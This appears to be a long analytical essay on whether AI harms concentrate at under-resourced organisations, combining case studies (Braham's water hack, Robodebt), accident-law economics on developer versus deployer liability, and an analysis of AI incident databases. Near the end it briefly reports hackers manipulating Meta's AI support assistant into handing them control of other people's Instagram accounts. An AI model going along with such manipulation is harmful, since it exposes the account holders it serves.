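# Do AI harms concentrate at the organisations least able to manage them?

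## What a low-capacity deployer is, and how harm reaches one

Organisations of every size now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from national tax offices to towns with a handful of employees. A large organisation can hire engineers to test a system and lawyers to check that its use is legal. A small town, a rural hospital or an understaffed agency may run much the same software without either. This difference underlies a common hypothesis in AI governance, that AI harms concentrate at the organisations least able to manage them. If that is right, there is a case for holding AI developers responsible for more of the damage, and for strict protective settings in their products. Otherwise, rules based on the hypothesis will focus on the wrong organisations.

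On July 27, 2026, a water plant operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the town's well had stopped feeding its water tower. Hackers had entered the control system and switched the well off. Braham has about 1,700 residents and two people in its public works department. Staff had the water running again within an hour and a half, according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). The town then took the plant off the internet, so someone must now be there in person to change anything. The mayor said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that another employee or new security technology would strain a budget that depends heavily on state aid.

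Australia's Department of Human Services had 35,327 employees in November 2016, according to its *Answer to Question on Notice* (2017). Around that Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 automated debt notices a week to people who had received welfare payments, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared. People whose earnings varied could appear to owe money, and had to disprove the debt or pay it. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

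Braham looks like the hypothesis come true. The department looks like a counterexample, unless "least able to manage" means something other than small.

### Developers, deployers, affected persons and targets

A *developer*, called a "provider" in the European Union's AI Act, builds an AI system or model and supplies it to others. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work and answers for that use. One organisation can be both, because the Act's definition of a provider, as published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A national agency that builds and uses its own AI system therefore holds both roles, and so might a town that commissions a chatbot and runs it under the town's name.

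*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that, according to experts from the financial industry, smaller institutions have less capacity to build or adapt AI in-house and may rely more on vendors. Those experts came largely from big institutions, so this is an outside view of the small ones.

An *affected person* is someone harmed by an AI system's output or misuse, whether or not they use the system. The Act's preamble supports distinguishing affected people from deployers, since according to Recital 13, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. A *target* is an organisation that someone else attacks using AI, whether or not the organisation runs any AI itself.

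The usual starting point for defining an *AI incident* is the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which describes one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines harm as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is an AI hazard. Because the definition of an incident includes indirect harm, it covers cases where a clerk follows a system's bad advice as well as cases where the system acts alone.

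Neither of the two scenes is clearly an AI incident. Braham suffered a harm on the OECD's list, but McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, describes attackers targeting devices exposed on the internet, some with unchanged factory passwords, and mentions no use of AI by them. In Robodebt, a computer did cause the harm, but it applied a fixed averaging rule. An AI system in the Act's sense, as the European Commission's *Article 3* sets it out, "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and dividing a yearly figure into fortnights involves very little inference. Both cases are still evidence of how a town comes to leave devices exposed and how an agency goes on issuing wrong decisions, but not of how often AI does harm.

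### Four parts of capacity

Security researcher Wendy Nather uses the term "security poverty line" to describe the problem of organisations that cannot protect themselves. Jisc's *Security Poverty* (2022) summarises her view that protection takes resources, the expertise to apply them, and capability, which includes enough influence to get past people who block a fix. Similarly, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them. For AI deployers, it helps to divide capacity into money, technical staff, legal advice and the authority to stop a system.

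Money pays for prevention and covers losses afterwards. A lack of it does not always lead to harm, because a low-capacity organisation can manage its risk fairly well by declining the technology. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin that he had deliberately kept remote technology out of his own wastewater system because keeping it secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

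A low-capacity deployer may have no technical staff. An official at the nonprofit Center for Internet Security said in Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* that in some small communities the person in charge of computers might also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. A deployer can also have technical staff who are busy with other work, a shortage that a headcount would miss. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical studies, describes companies that assign their engineers and data scientists to building models first, which leaves little technical capacity for fairness testing.

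Legal advice matters because many AI harms are breaches of someone's rights, and these can be hard to recognise without it. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), an interview study, found staff who could neither assess vendors' claims nor make sure that systems met regulatory requirements.

The authority to stop a system is the part of an organisation's capacity that outsiders see least. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Australian department, voiced reservations that the debt proposal was going forward without being tested with policy, legal or external stakeholders. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt pressed for time. SBS reported that a separate department, Social Services, obtained legal advice that November that averaging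 did not accord with the legislation, and that a former director there called the advice "black and white". The department's former principal legal officer later told the public inquiry that a "very siloed" culture had held in-house lawyers back, according to Lawyers Weekly. So the government had lawyers who knew the answer but lacked the power to halt the proposal.

Braham, by contrast, had little money and no security specialists, but its crew took the plant offline and switched to manual control within hours of noticing the fault. Plymouth, a suburb of about 80,000 people hit in the same wave of attacks, had more of both. Its IT division disconnected the affected equipment, StateScoop reported, and its public works director told MPR News that the city plans for such events and had put on extra staff.

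The ministers and senior officials behind Robodebt could have stopped it at any time. Joel Townsend, an administrative law specialist interviewed by LSJ, blamed a lack of willingness to engage with the view that the scheme was unlawful. If capacity included willingness, every disaster would count as proof of low capacity and the hypothesis could not be proved wrong. Authority to stop a system should therefore mean only that the people who could see the harm had the power to halt the system, or a dependable way of reaching someone who did.

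A low-capacity deployer, on this account, does not have enough of the four parts to prevent or absorb the harm its system could do. How much capacity is enough depends on the system. Two people can manage a spelling checker, but perhaps not a program that decides who gets benefits. Size is therefore only a stand-in for capacity. Most data sort organisations by revenue or population, which don't measure whether a caseworker can overrule the computer.

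### Two routes of harm

Harm can reach a weak organisation when its own AI system fails, for example when a chatbot gives residents wrong advice or a fraud detector flags innocent people. The organisation is then a deployer, and the people hurt are usually its clients, patients or citizens. Low capacity makes a failure more likely to go unnoticed, but it also keeps some systems from going live. In the interview study of mission-driven organisations, official projects stalled at the pilot stage while staff regularly used tools such as ChatGPT in their own workflows. The organisation's controls do not cover this kind of use, and most counts of deployments would miss it too.

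The other route is an attack in which someone uses AI against the organisation, which may have no AI systems of its own. It is exposed by ordinary weaknesses such as old equipment, no list of what is connected to the network, and nobody to install fixes. Axios reports that AI is speeding up the discovery and exploitation of such flaws, and that even if state and local governments had AI tools to find them, they would probably lack the people and money to fix them all. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, treats an organisation's capacity to respond as a form of prevention too, because unclear authority and a poorly trained workforce make it easier for an intruder to get in and spread.

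How often attackers use AI is harder to establish. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025), small businesses named AI-powered attacks as a root cause in more than 40% of cyber events. A small firm with no security staff is unlikely to know what tools its attacker used, so that figure is better read as a measure of what firms believe. Attackers don't need AI to exploit unchanged passwords like those in the Minnesota attacks.

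The two routes call for different measurements and different remedies. Testing a town's chatbot does not protect the town's pump controls from attack. Incidents per deployment can't be calculated for an organisation that is only a target, because it has no deployments, so the sensible measure there is successful attacks per organisation. An organisation can also be both deployer and target, when an attacker manipulates the AI system it runs.

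### Who ends up paying

The organisation where an incident happens often passes the loss on. A business may absorb it, claim on insurance or raise its prices, and the Identity Theft Resource Center found small businesses passing the costs of cybercrime to consumers. A public body has no owners to absorb the loss, so taxpayers pay. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$971 million in costs among government agencies, a A$1.2 billion settlement and A$30 million for the public inquiry. The scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion. In a town like Braham, the state may end up paying through its aid, or residents may go without some other service.

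The people affected by an incident often bear the loss first. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people who had been on welfare, or roughly A$2,000 each. Refunds came years later and could not make up for the time in between. A loss that is minor for a large department can be a crisis for a household, so any statement about an incident's severity has to specify the person or organisation affected.

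### Three meanings of "concentrates"

The claim that AI harm concentrates at low-capacity organisations can mean that they have more incidents per deployment (a higher *incident rate*) or that they account for a larger *share of total harm* than other organisations do. It can also mean that an incident there costs whoever bears the loss a larger proportion of their yearly revenue, budget or income (a higher *relative loss*).

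A hypothetical example shows that the incident rate and relative loss can be highest at small organisations while most of the total loss falls on a large one. Suppose 1,000 towns, each with a budget of $2 million, run one AI system apiece. Each system has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure costs $50,000. A national agency with a budget of $50 billion runs one system, which has a 1% chance of failing at a cost of $1 billion. The towns have twice the incident rate, and each failure costs them a larger share of their budget (2.5% against 2%). Yet the towns together lose $1 million in an average year and the agency loses $10 million, or ten of every eleven dollars lost. The agency's system would not fail in about nine decades out of ten, and anyone studying one of those decades would find harm only in the towns.

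Real figures diverge in the same way, though the best ones cover cyber incidents in general, not AI. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a database of more than 150,000 security incidents. Firms with under $100 million in yearly revenue have the largest share of incidents because there are so many of them. When Cyentia adjusts for the number of firms, the order reverses. On its index, a score above 1 means a group has more incidents than its number of firms would suggest. Firms under $10 million score 0.53, and those above $100 billion score 620. The index doesn't measure incidents per system, which could be lower at the largest firms because they run far more systems.

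Smaller firms typically lose less money but a larger share of their revenue. In Cyentia's data, the median loss is $357,000 for firms with revenue under $100 million and $2.2 million for firms above $10 billion. Those losses equal about 0.36% of a year's revenue for a firm earning exactly $100 million and about 0.02% for one earning exactly $10 billion. The gap is at least sixteenfold, and wider for firms further from those boundaries. Claims Journal (2020), citing an earlier edition of the study, reported that firms earning under $100,000 a year would probably lose a quarter of annual earnings in a data breach.

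NetDiligence, a cyber-risk firm, analysed 10,402 insurance claims from cyber incidents between 2020 and 2024, and 98% came from small and medium-sized firms, Carrier Management (2025) reported. Large companies made the other 2% of claims but bore 51% of the costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*. Whether cyber harm appears to concentrate among small firms therefore depends on whether one counts claims or costs.

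### Rival explanations

Whether or not harm clusters at weak organisations, something other than capacity may explain the pattern. The simplest alternative is scale. A system that sends 20,000 notices a week will hurt more people than one that serves a town of 1,700, whoever runs it. If scale explains the pattern, harm per person processed should be similar at large and small deployers, whereas if capacity explains it, that rate should be higher where capacity is low.

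Harm can also come from *bad intent or unlawful policy* rather than a lack of capacity. More engineers would not have made income averaging lawful, and might have got the notices out faster. Telling the two causes apart requires knowing what the decision-makers knew, and when. An agency that never learned its system was wrong had a capacity problem, but one that learned and carried on had a different kind of problem, even if some of its staff objected unsuccessfully.

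Incident records also have a *reporting bias*, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and made public. Cyentia attributes the public sector's high incident frequency to stricter disclosure rules than those for private firms. The records could also be biased the other way, since an organisation with nobody to check its AI system may never discover that it failed. WNOV (2026) reported that the Minnesota attacks affected roughly 30 water systems, but only four had become public and the state classed the rest as "nonpublic". One of the four was Braham, which had needed to ask its residents to use less water.

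## What the economics of accidents predicts

Incident records are incomplete, so it helps to know what pattern to expect before turning to them. Scholars developed the economics of accident law for barges, cars and power plants, but it applies to any activity that can hurt outsiders. Under fairly ordinary conditions, it predicts a higher incident rate at low-capacity deployers, but it makes no general prediction about which deployers cause most of the harm.

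### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in *The costs of accidents* (1970) that the goal of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them as far as fairness allows. This goal does not require preventing every accident, because spending $30,000 to prevent $15,000 of expected harm leaves society $15,000 poorer.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, concluded that efficiency favours putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, whom economists call the *least-cost avoider*. This need not be the party closest to the accident, or the one most people would blame. If nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily strike a deal with whoever it turns out to be. For an AI system, that usually means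 the developer or the deployer, because they already have a contract with each other. A benefits claimant has no contract with the developer and no way to negotiate with the agency over its software.

Their grounds for choosing a rule included the distribution of wealth as well as efficiency. Distribution matters here because the cheapest arrangement can leave the losses with the people who have the least.

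### The Hand formula

In January 1944, workers moving barges in New York Harbor readjusted the mooring lines on a barge called the *Anna C*. The lines failed, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Should the barge's owner have kept someone on board?

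In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty to take precautions depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, alongside the two companies whose workers had handled the lines.

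Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one modern economists use under that name. Hand's P times L is the whole expected loss, while the modern version counts only the part that the precaution would remove, since a barge with an attendant can still sink. The calculations below use the modern version because it is the better guide to whether a precaution is worth its cost.

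### A thousand deployers

Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same AI system, 900 of them small and 100 large. An accident costs the people it harms $1 million. Without care, an organisation has a 2% chance of an accident each year. Care, such as testing the system and having a competent person check its decisions, cuts that chance to 0.5%. Care therefore reduces the expected harm by 1.5% of $1 million, or $15,000 a year, at any organisation.

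The cost of care differs, however. A large deployer already employs testers and lawyers, so care costs it $5,000 a year, while a small one has to hire them from outside for $30,000. If every deployer follows the Hand formula, the large ones take care and the small ones don't. The small deployers then have 18 expected accidents a year (900 × 2%) and the large ones 0.5 (100 × 0.5%), an incident rate four times as high at small deployers.

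The small deployers in this example have more accidents because care costs them more than the harm it prevents, not because they are reckless, ignorant or short of cash. This prediction depends on the cost of care not shrinking in proportion to the size of the organisation. That seems plausible for testing, where much of the work is the same whether a system handles a hundred cases a year or a million. It is less plausible for a small office where one person knows every client and would spot a wrong decision at once. If care cost a small deployer $10,000, the difference in accident rates would disappear.

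The legal rule determines who bears these losses. Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The small deployers acted reasonably by the Hand formula, so they owe nothing, and affected persons bear the full $18 million a year. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays whether or not it was careless. The small deployers would then owe the $18 million, but they still wouldn't take care, because paying for accidents is cheaper than preventing them. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) point out in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that strict liability has a practical advantage for AI because a court doesn't have to work out how much precaution would have been ideal.

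### Deployers that cannot pay

Both rules work only if the injurer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used the term *judgment-proof* for injurers who cannot pay the full damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so treats it as a $30,000 accident.

If each small deployer has $200,000 in assets, care now saves it 1.5% of that, or $3,000 a year, although the care still prevents $15,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the small deployers pay for $3.6 million of the $18 million in yearly harm, and affected persons bear the other $14.4 million.

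The accident count hasn't changed, because the small deployers were already going without care. Their lack of assets matters once somebody makes care cheaper. Suppose a state government offers small deployers a shared testing service for $10,000 a year. A small deployer that could pay for its accidents would sign up, because the service would cut its expected accident payments by $15,000. One with $200,000 in assets would not, because its expected payments would fall by only $3,000. Under strict liability, a deployer needs about $667,000 in assets before the service pays for itself. Subsidising the service or requiring deployers to use it could solve this problem.

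Shavell found that negligence gives judgment-proof injurers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because proper care lets them escape liability altogether under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. Under negligence, a deployer that refused an available $10,000 testing service would be liable for the resulting harm, so buying the service would pay off for any deployer with more than $500,000 in assets. Neither rule would give a deployer with $200,000 enough incentive to buy it.

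Judgment-proof injurers also take on too much risky activity. Shavell illustrates this with an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because it can lose only its $100 million in assets, even though an accident could cost billions. In the small-deployer example, running the system without care causes $20,000 of expected harm a year, but the deployer expects to pay only $4,000 of it. If the system saves the deployer $10,000 a year, the deployer will run it even though the expected harm exceeds the savings.

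Judgment-proof injurers have little reason to buy insurance, which might otherwise solve both problems. In this example, a fair premium for full cover would be $20,000 a year, of which $16,000 would pay for losses that the deployer would never have had to meet. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can see whether the deployer takes care and lower the premium accordingly. Shavell showed that if the insurer can't see this, a fully insured injurer takes no care. An insurer can easily check whether a town has bought testing, but would find it much harder to judge whether the town's caseworkers question the system's output. Regulators could instead require deployers to hold enough assets to pay for an accident, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such requirements can keep low-asset parties out of activities they should be able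 to take part in.

This theory fits a small company better than a town, which can raise money from taxpayers if the damages exceed what it has in the bank. But the officials who chose the system don't pay the damages themselves, so the threat of losing money may have less effect on them.

### Moving the precaution to the developer

Suppose the developer can build the precaution into the system for all 1,000 deployers at a cost of $4 million a year. Every deployer's chance of an accident is then 0.5%, and expected accidents fall from 18.5 to 5. This table compares the arrangements.

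| Arrangement | Accidents at small deployers | Accidents at large deployers | Yearly harm | Yearly cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes care | 18 | 2 | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Each deployer follows the Hand formula | 18 | 0.5 | $18.5 million | $0.5 million | $19 million |
| The law makes every deployer take care | 4.5 | 0.5 | $5 million | $27.5 million | $32.5 million |
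| The developer builds care in | 4.5 | 0.5 | $5 million | $4 million | $9 million |

Forcing small deployers to take care prevents as many accidents as the developer's fix does, but it costs so much that doing nothing would be better. The developer is the least-cost avoider because it pays for the work once, while the small deployers would have to pay 900 times. Whether the fix is worth building depends on the number of customers. A developer selling only to 200 small towns would spend $4 million to prevent $3 million of harm a year.

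Several writers on AI reach the same conclusion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a review of liability for severe AI accidents, reports that researchers tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders. The operator's role shrinks as a system becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between the developer's and the operator's knowledge of it widens. That gap is presumably widest at low-capacity deployers. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that manufacturers and deployers should together pay for all physical injuries from AI because they are the cheapest avoiders whom the law can deter. Much of the harm a benefits system does is financial, so this argument would not cover it. Drawing on Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), a review in the law journal Jotwell identifies a practical advantage of the cheapest-avoider approach,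 which is that a court can ask who could have prevented the harm cheaply without first explaining why an opaque model produced a particular output.

If deployers can pay for accidents, they will want a safer product and pay more for it, so the law may not have to make the developer pay. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) proved that in a competitive market where buyers can see how safe a product is, it is best to hold only users liable when they can pay for the harm they cause.

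In the example, if the small deployers could pay damages in full under strict liability, each would pay up to $15,000 a year for the developer's fix. Each large deployer would pay up to $5,000, because the fix saves it the cost of its own care. Together they would pay up to $14 million for a fix that costs $4 million, so the developer would build it. If each small deployer has only $200,000, it will pay at most $3,000. The developer can then collect at most $3.2 million, so it doesn't build the fix.

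Low capacity weakens the market in another way. Buyers in Hay and Spier's model can judge safety before they buy, but a deployer without technical staff may not be able to, so it may refuse to pay extra for a safer system even if it has the money.

Hay and Spier proposed *residual-manufacturer liability* for users who can't pay in full, in which the user pays as much as it can and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the example, each accident at a small deployer would cost the deployer $200,000 and the developer $800,000. The developer would expect to pay $14.4 million a year without the fix and $7.6 million with it ($4 million for the fix and $3.6 million for the remaining accidents), so it builds the fix. If it passes the $7.6 million on to its customers equally, each pays $7,600 more a year. Customers as a group end up $4.4 million a year worse off, and affected persons $14.4 million better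 off.

### When large deployers have larger accidents

So far every accident has cost $1 million. A national agency's system may reach hundreds of thousands of people, so suppose instead that an accident at a large deployer costs $50 million. Large deployers still take care and still have half an accident a year between them, which now costs $25 million, against $18 million for the small deployers' 18 accidents. The large deployers cause more harm in total, although the incident rate at the small ones is still four times as high. This is true whenever an accident at a large deployer costs more than $36 million.

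The developer's fix also removes a smaller share of the total harm. It cuts the harm at small deployers from $18 million to $4.5 million but does nothing for the large ones, which were already taking the same precaution. About 85% of the remaining harm comes from the large deployers. The theory therefore supports built-in precautions as protection for people who depend on weak organisations, but where large accidents are this costly, such precautions don't prevent most of the harm. The large deployers would need a further precaution, and at $50 million an accident they could justify spending a great deal on one.

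### Objections to making the developer pay

The case for developer liability depends on a built-in precaution working as well as care taken on the spot. Critics can fairly object that the deployer knows some relevant facts that the developer does not. A developer may not know that a county's old records use one code for two different things, or that a clinic runs the system on patients it was never designed for. Buiten and colleagues accept that producers control a system's safety features, but note that operators decide when to use it and can watch it at work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI supply chains, exempts foundation model providers from liability for a similar reason, which is that they do not fully control how customers deploy their models.

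How much this matters depends on how well the fix works without local knowledge. In the original example, where an accident costs $1 million everywhere, the developer's fix is worth its cost only if it prevents at least about 30% as much harm as a deployer's own care would.

Local knowledge becomes a bigger problem if the precautions work only in combination. Suppose the risk falls only if the developer spends $4,000 per deployer on its part and the deployer spends $10,000 to have someone check the output. Together they would spend $14,000 to prevent $15,000 of harm, so both should act. But if a court splits the damages equally, the deployer saves only $7,500 by checking, so it won't. Buiten and colleagues show that splitting the damages generally produces too little care in such cases. They suggest charging each party for the extra harm that its lack of care could have caused. In their illustration,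 a lack of care by either party raises the chance of a €1 million accident from 3% to 5%, and each would pay €400,000 after an accident. A deployer with assets of €200,000 could not pay its share, so even this remedy fails for the deployers with the least capacity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the general lesson from accident economics that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them encourages that party to do too little.

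The example assumes that a precaution keeps working once it is in place, but attackers can adapt to it. A comment on *principles for product liability with application to ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that one central design change can spare every user from constant vigilance. Designing against malice is harder, so the economic case for developer liability is stronger for deployers' mistakes than for AI-assisted attacks, where the attacker may not even be using the developer's product.

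The example also assumes that deployers' own care stays the same, but deployers may take less care once the developer pays. If the developer pays all damages from the first dollar, large deployers have no financial reason to spend $5,000 on care. Most small deployers were taking no care anyway. The change does no harm if the built-in fix fully replaces the large deployers' care. If it can't replace their local checks, their accidents could rise from 0.5 to two a year. At $50 million each, that is $75 million of extra harm a year, far more than the small deployers cause in total. Hay and Spier's residual rule avoids this problem because large deployers would still pay for their own accidents.

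*Higher prices* could undermine the assumption that all 1,000 deployers keep using the system. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) find that raising a manufacturer's share of liability can make it invest more in safety, but may also slow the spread of the technology. Hay and Spier show that when customers differ, liability can drive away the harmless ones. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. 99% of users cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer must cover the harm, it has to charge at least $13, so the harmless users leave and the price rises to $310 for the dangerous 1% who remain.

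Whether the same would happen with AI depends on which customers are more sensitive to price. Hay and Spier find that if the risky users are the first to leave, making the manufacturer pay works better than leaving liability with the users alone, at least in their simplified case where users have no assets and cannot take care. Small deployers are probably more sensitive to price than large ones. If they are also riskier, as the hypothesis holds, higher prices are a weaker objection than they first appear. Some departures would be desirable, since a town should not run a system that saves it less than the harm the system does. Others would be wasteful. With the fix in place, a small deployer causes $5,000 of expected harm a year, but under the residual rule it would face costs of $8,600, made up of the price increase and its own expected damages. A town that gains $7,000 a year from the system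 would therefore drop it, although the gain exceeds the harm.

Developers might also *refuse small customers*, contrary to the assumption that they serve everyone on the same terms. Under the residual rule, a small deployer costs the developer $4,000 a year in expected damages even with the fix, while a large one costs it nothing. A large deployer paying the common price in effect pays for the small ones' accidents as well as its own. A rival could win the large deployers by selling only to them at a lower price. The original developer would then have to charge small customers more, demand proof of insurance or turn them away. Some small organisations might then manage without AI, but staff at others might turn to chatbots that nobody in the organisation oversees.

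A developer might instead keep its small customers and write contracts that make them repay whatever it has to pay out. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes a joint duty on developers and deployers to correct unlawful outcomes, which developers could not shift to deployers by contract. Such a ban may matter less for judgment-proof deployers, because a town with $200,000 can't repay an $800,000 bill whatever it has signed. It would mainly benefit deployers with enough money to make a repayment clause worth enforcing.

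Liability also costs money to enforce, which the example leaves out. Hay and Spier note that making manufacturers pay is sensible only if the damages users leave unpaid are large enough to justify the extra litigation. That may well be true at $800,000 an accident, but legal fees could easily exceed the loss from a wrongly refused benefit worth a few hundred dollars. Many such small harms might never reach a court unless the people affected can sue together. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a law Colorado passed in 2026 divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

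The most serious challenge is that organisations may not respond to expected damages at all. Schwartz reviews the evidence on whether accident law deters dangerous conduct and describes a long line of critics who doubt that it changes behaviour as economists suggest. The doubt applies to developers as much as to deployers, and to large organisations too. In the example, the large deployers take care because $5,000 is less than $15,000. If officials at ten of the hundred ignore the calculation, because stopping to test would embarrass a minister or delay a promised saving, expected accidents at large deployers rise from 0.5 to 0.65 a year. At $50 million per accident, that adds $7.5 million of harm a year, more than 40% of what all 900 small deployers cause.

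## What AI incident databases show about deployers

Testing the economists' prediction against real events requires knowing how many incidents each kind of deployer had and how many AI systems it ran. Three public databases record some of the incidents. For most AI harms, nobody has published the number of systems, so the databases are easy to misread as evidence for or against the prediction.

### How the databases find cases

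Volunteers have been sending news articles about alleged AI harms or near misses to the AI Incident Database (AIID) since November 2020, and human editors group the articles into incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions, 84% of which came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some also run keyword searches.

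The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers only an event that "becomes public", so it excludes failures that deployers keep quiet.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news-tracking platform into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, over six times as many as the AIID, but its method probably inflates the count. The software processes news in four-day windows, so a story that runs for months can be counted as several incidents.

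The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC both record something about who ran the system. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), a poster comparing the databases' fields, lists the developer and the responsible party for the AIID and the operator for the AIAAIC. The AIID also has fields for sector and public-sector use. The poster lists no field for a deployer's staff, budget or access to legal advice. Under the AIID's editors' guide, an incident's title names the system, developer or deployer only "when useful".

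Other researchers have added classifications to the AIID, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. This matters because, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeat incidents as its metadata.

The AIID's deployers can include people who misuse an AI system as well as the organisation that runs it. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts, and the AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Anyone sorting the AIID's deployers by size would have to decide whether to count the hackers as a very small organisation.

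### Who appears in the records

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) is the fullest study of who runs the systems in the AIID. It covers all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and their 4,743 attached reports. The researchers sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether the two were the same organisation, and labelled the groups harmed.

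The developer was also the deployer in almost 45% of incidents. Large technology companies, which the study identified from a list of 16 names such as Google, Tesla and Tencent, were involved in 35% of all incidents and 68% of those where the developer was also the deployer. Typical cases were Tesla crashes and social media feeds that pushed false content. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes, which people often post anonymously.

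In roughly a quarter of incidents, the developer and deployer were known and were different organisations, as when a town buys a vendor's product. In 37% of these, or about one in ten incidents in the whole database, the deployer was a government body and the people harmed were members of the public. A third of these roughly 95 government incidents concern police forces, and seven involve ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suspect that this focus partly reflects the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. The category also combines big-city police forces with village councils, so it doesn't show which governments are involved most often.

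Deployers' own accounts do little to fill in the missing detail. The AIID started tagging official responses in 2023, in the hope that companies would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the 163 reports editors tagged were official responses from a developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. None of the five gave enough technical detail for others to learn from. In a case where a sepsis prediction system made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model themselves. That response doesn't show whether the hospital had anyone able to do so.

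The largest dataset comes from a newer paper, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which pooled the three databases, removed reports without actual harm and merged duplicates. It contains 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two.

A language model then identified each incident's deployers from the underlying articles, using the EU AI Act's definition and ignoring the databases' own labels. It marked each deployer as named, described but unnamed ("a US regional bank"), or unknown. People using AI for private purposes, such as harassing an acquaintance, did not count as deployers, but someone running a scam for money or a journalist testing a chatbot did.

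The deployer was one of the harder things to code. When a smaller model recoded a tenth of the incidents, agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers and from 0.86 to 0.92 for developers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They could only check companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which excluded 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents. Another 329 involved companies without usable filings both before and after the incident. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the remaining 1,901.

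The 6,771 excluded incidents don't measure small organisations' share of the total. OpenAI, which was excluded because it was private, was linked to more incidents than any filer except Alphabet. Governments don't file either, whatever their size. The excluded incidents also include 1,706 cases of malicious use with no organisation named as the developer or deployer.

Listed companies had warned investors of the relevant kind of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they had only built the AI system, but before 24% of those in which they had only deployed it. These companies have lawyers and risk officers, so if they overlook the risks of systems they buy, organisations without either probably overlook more. Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest a less worrying explanation, that deployers may cover AI under general warnings about defective products.

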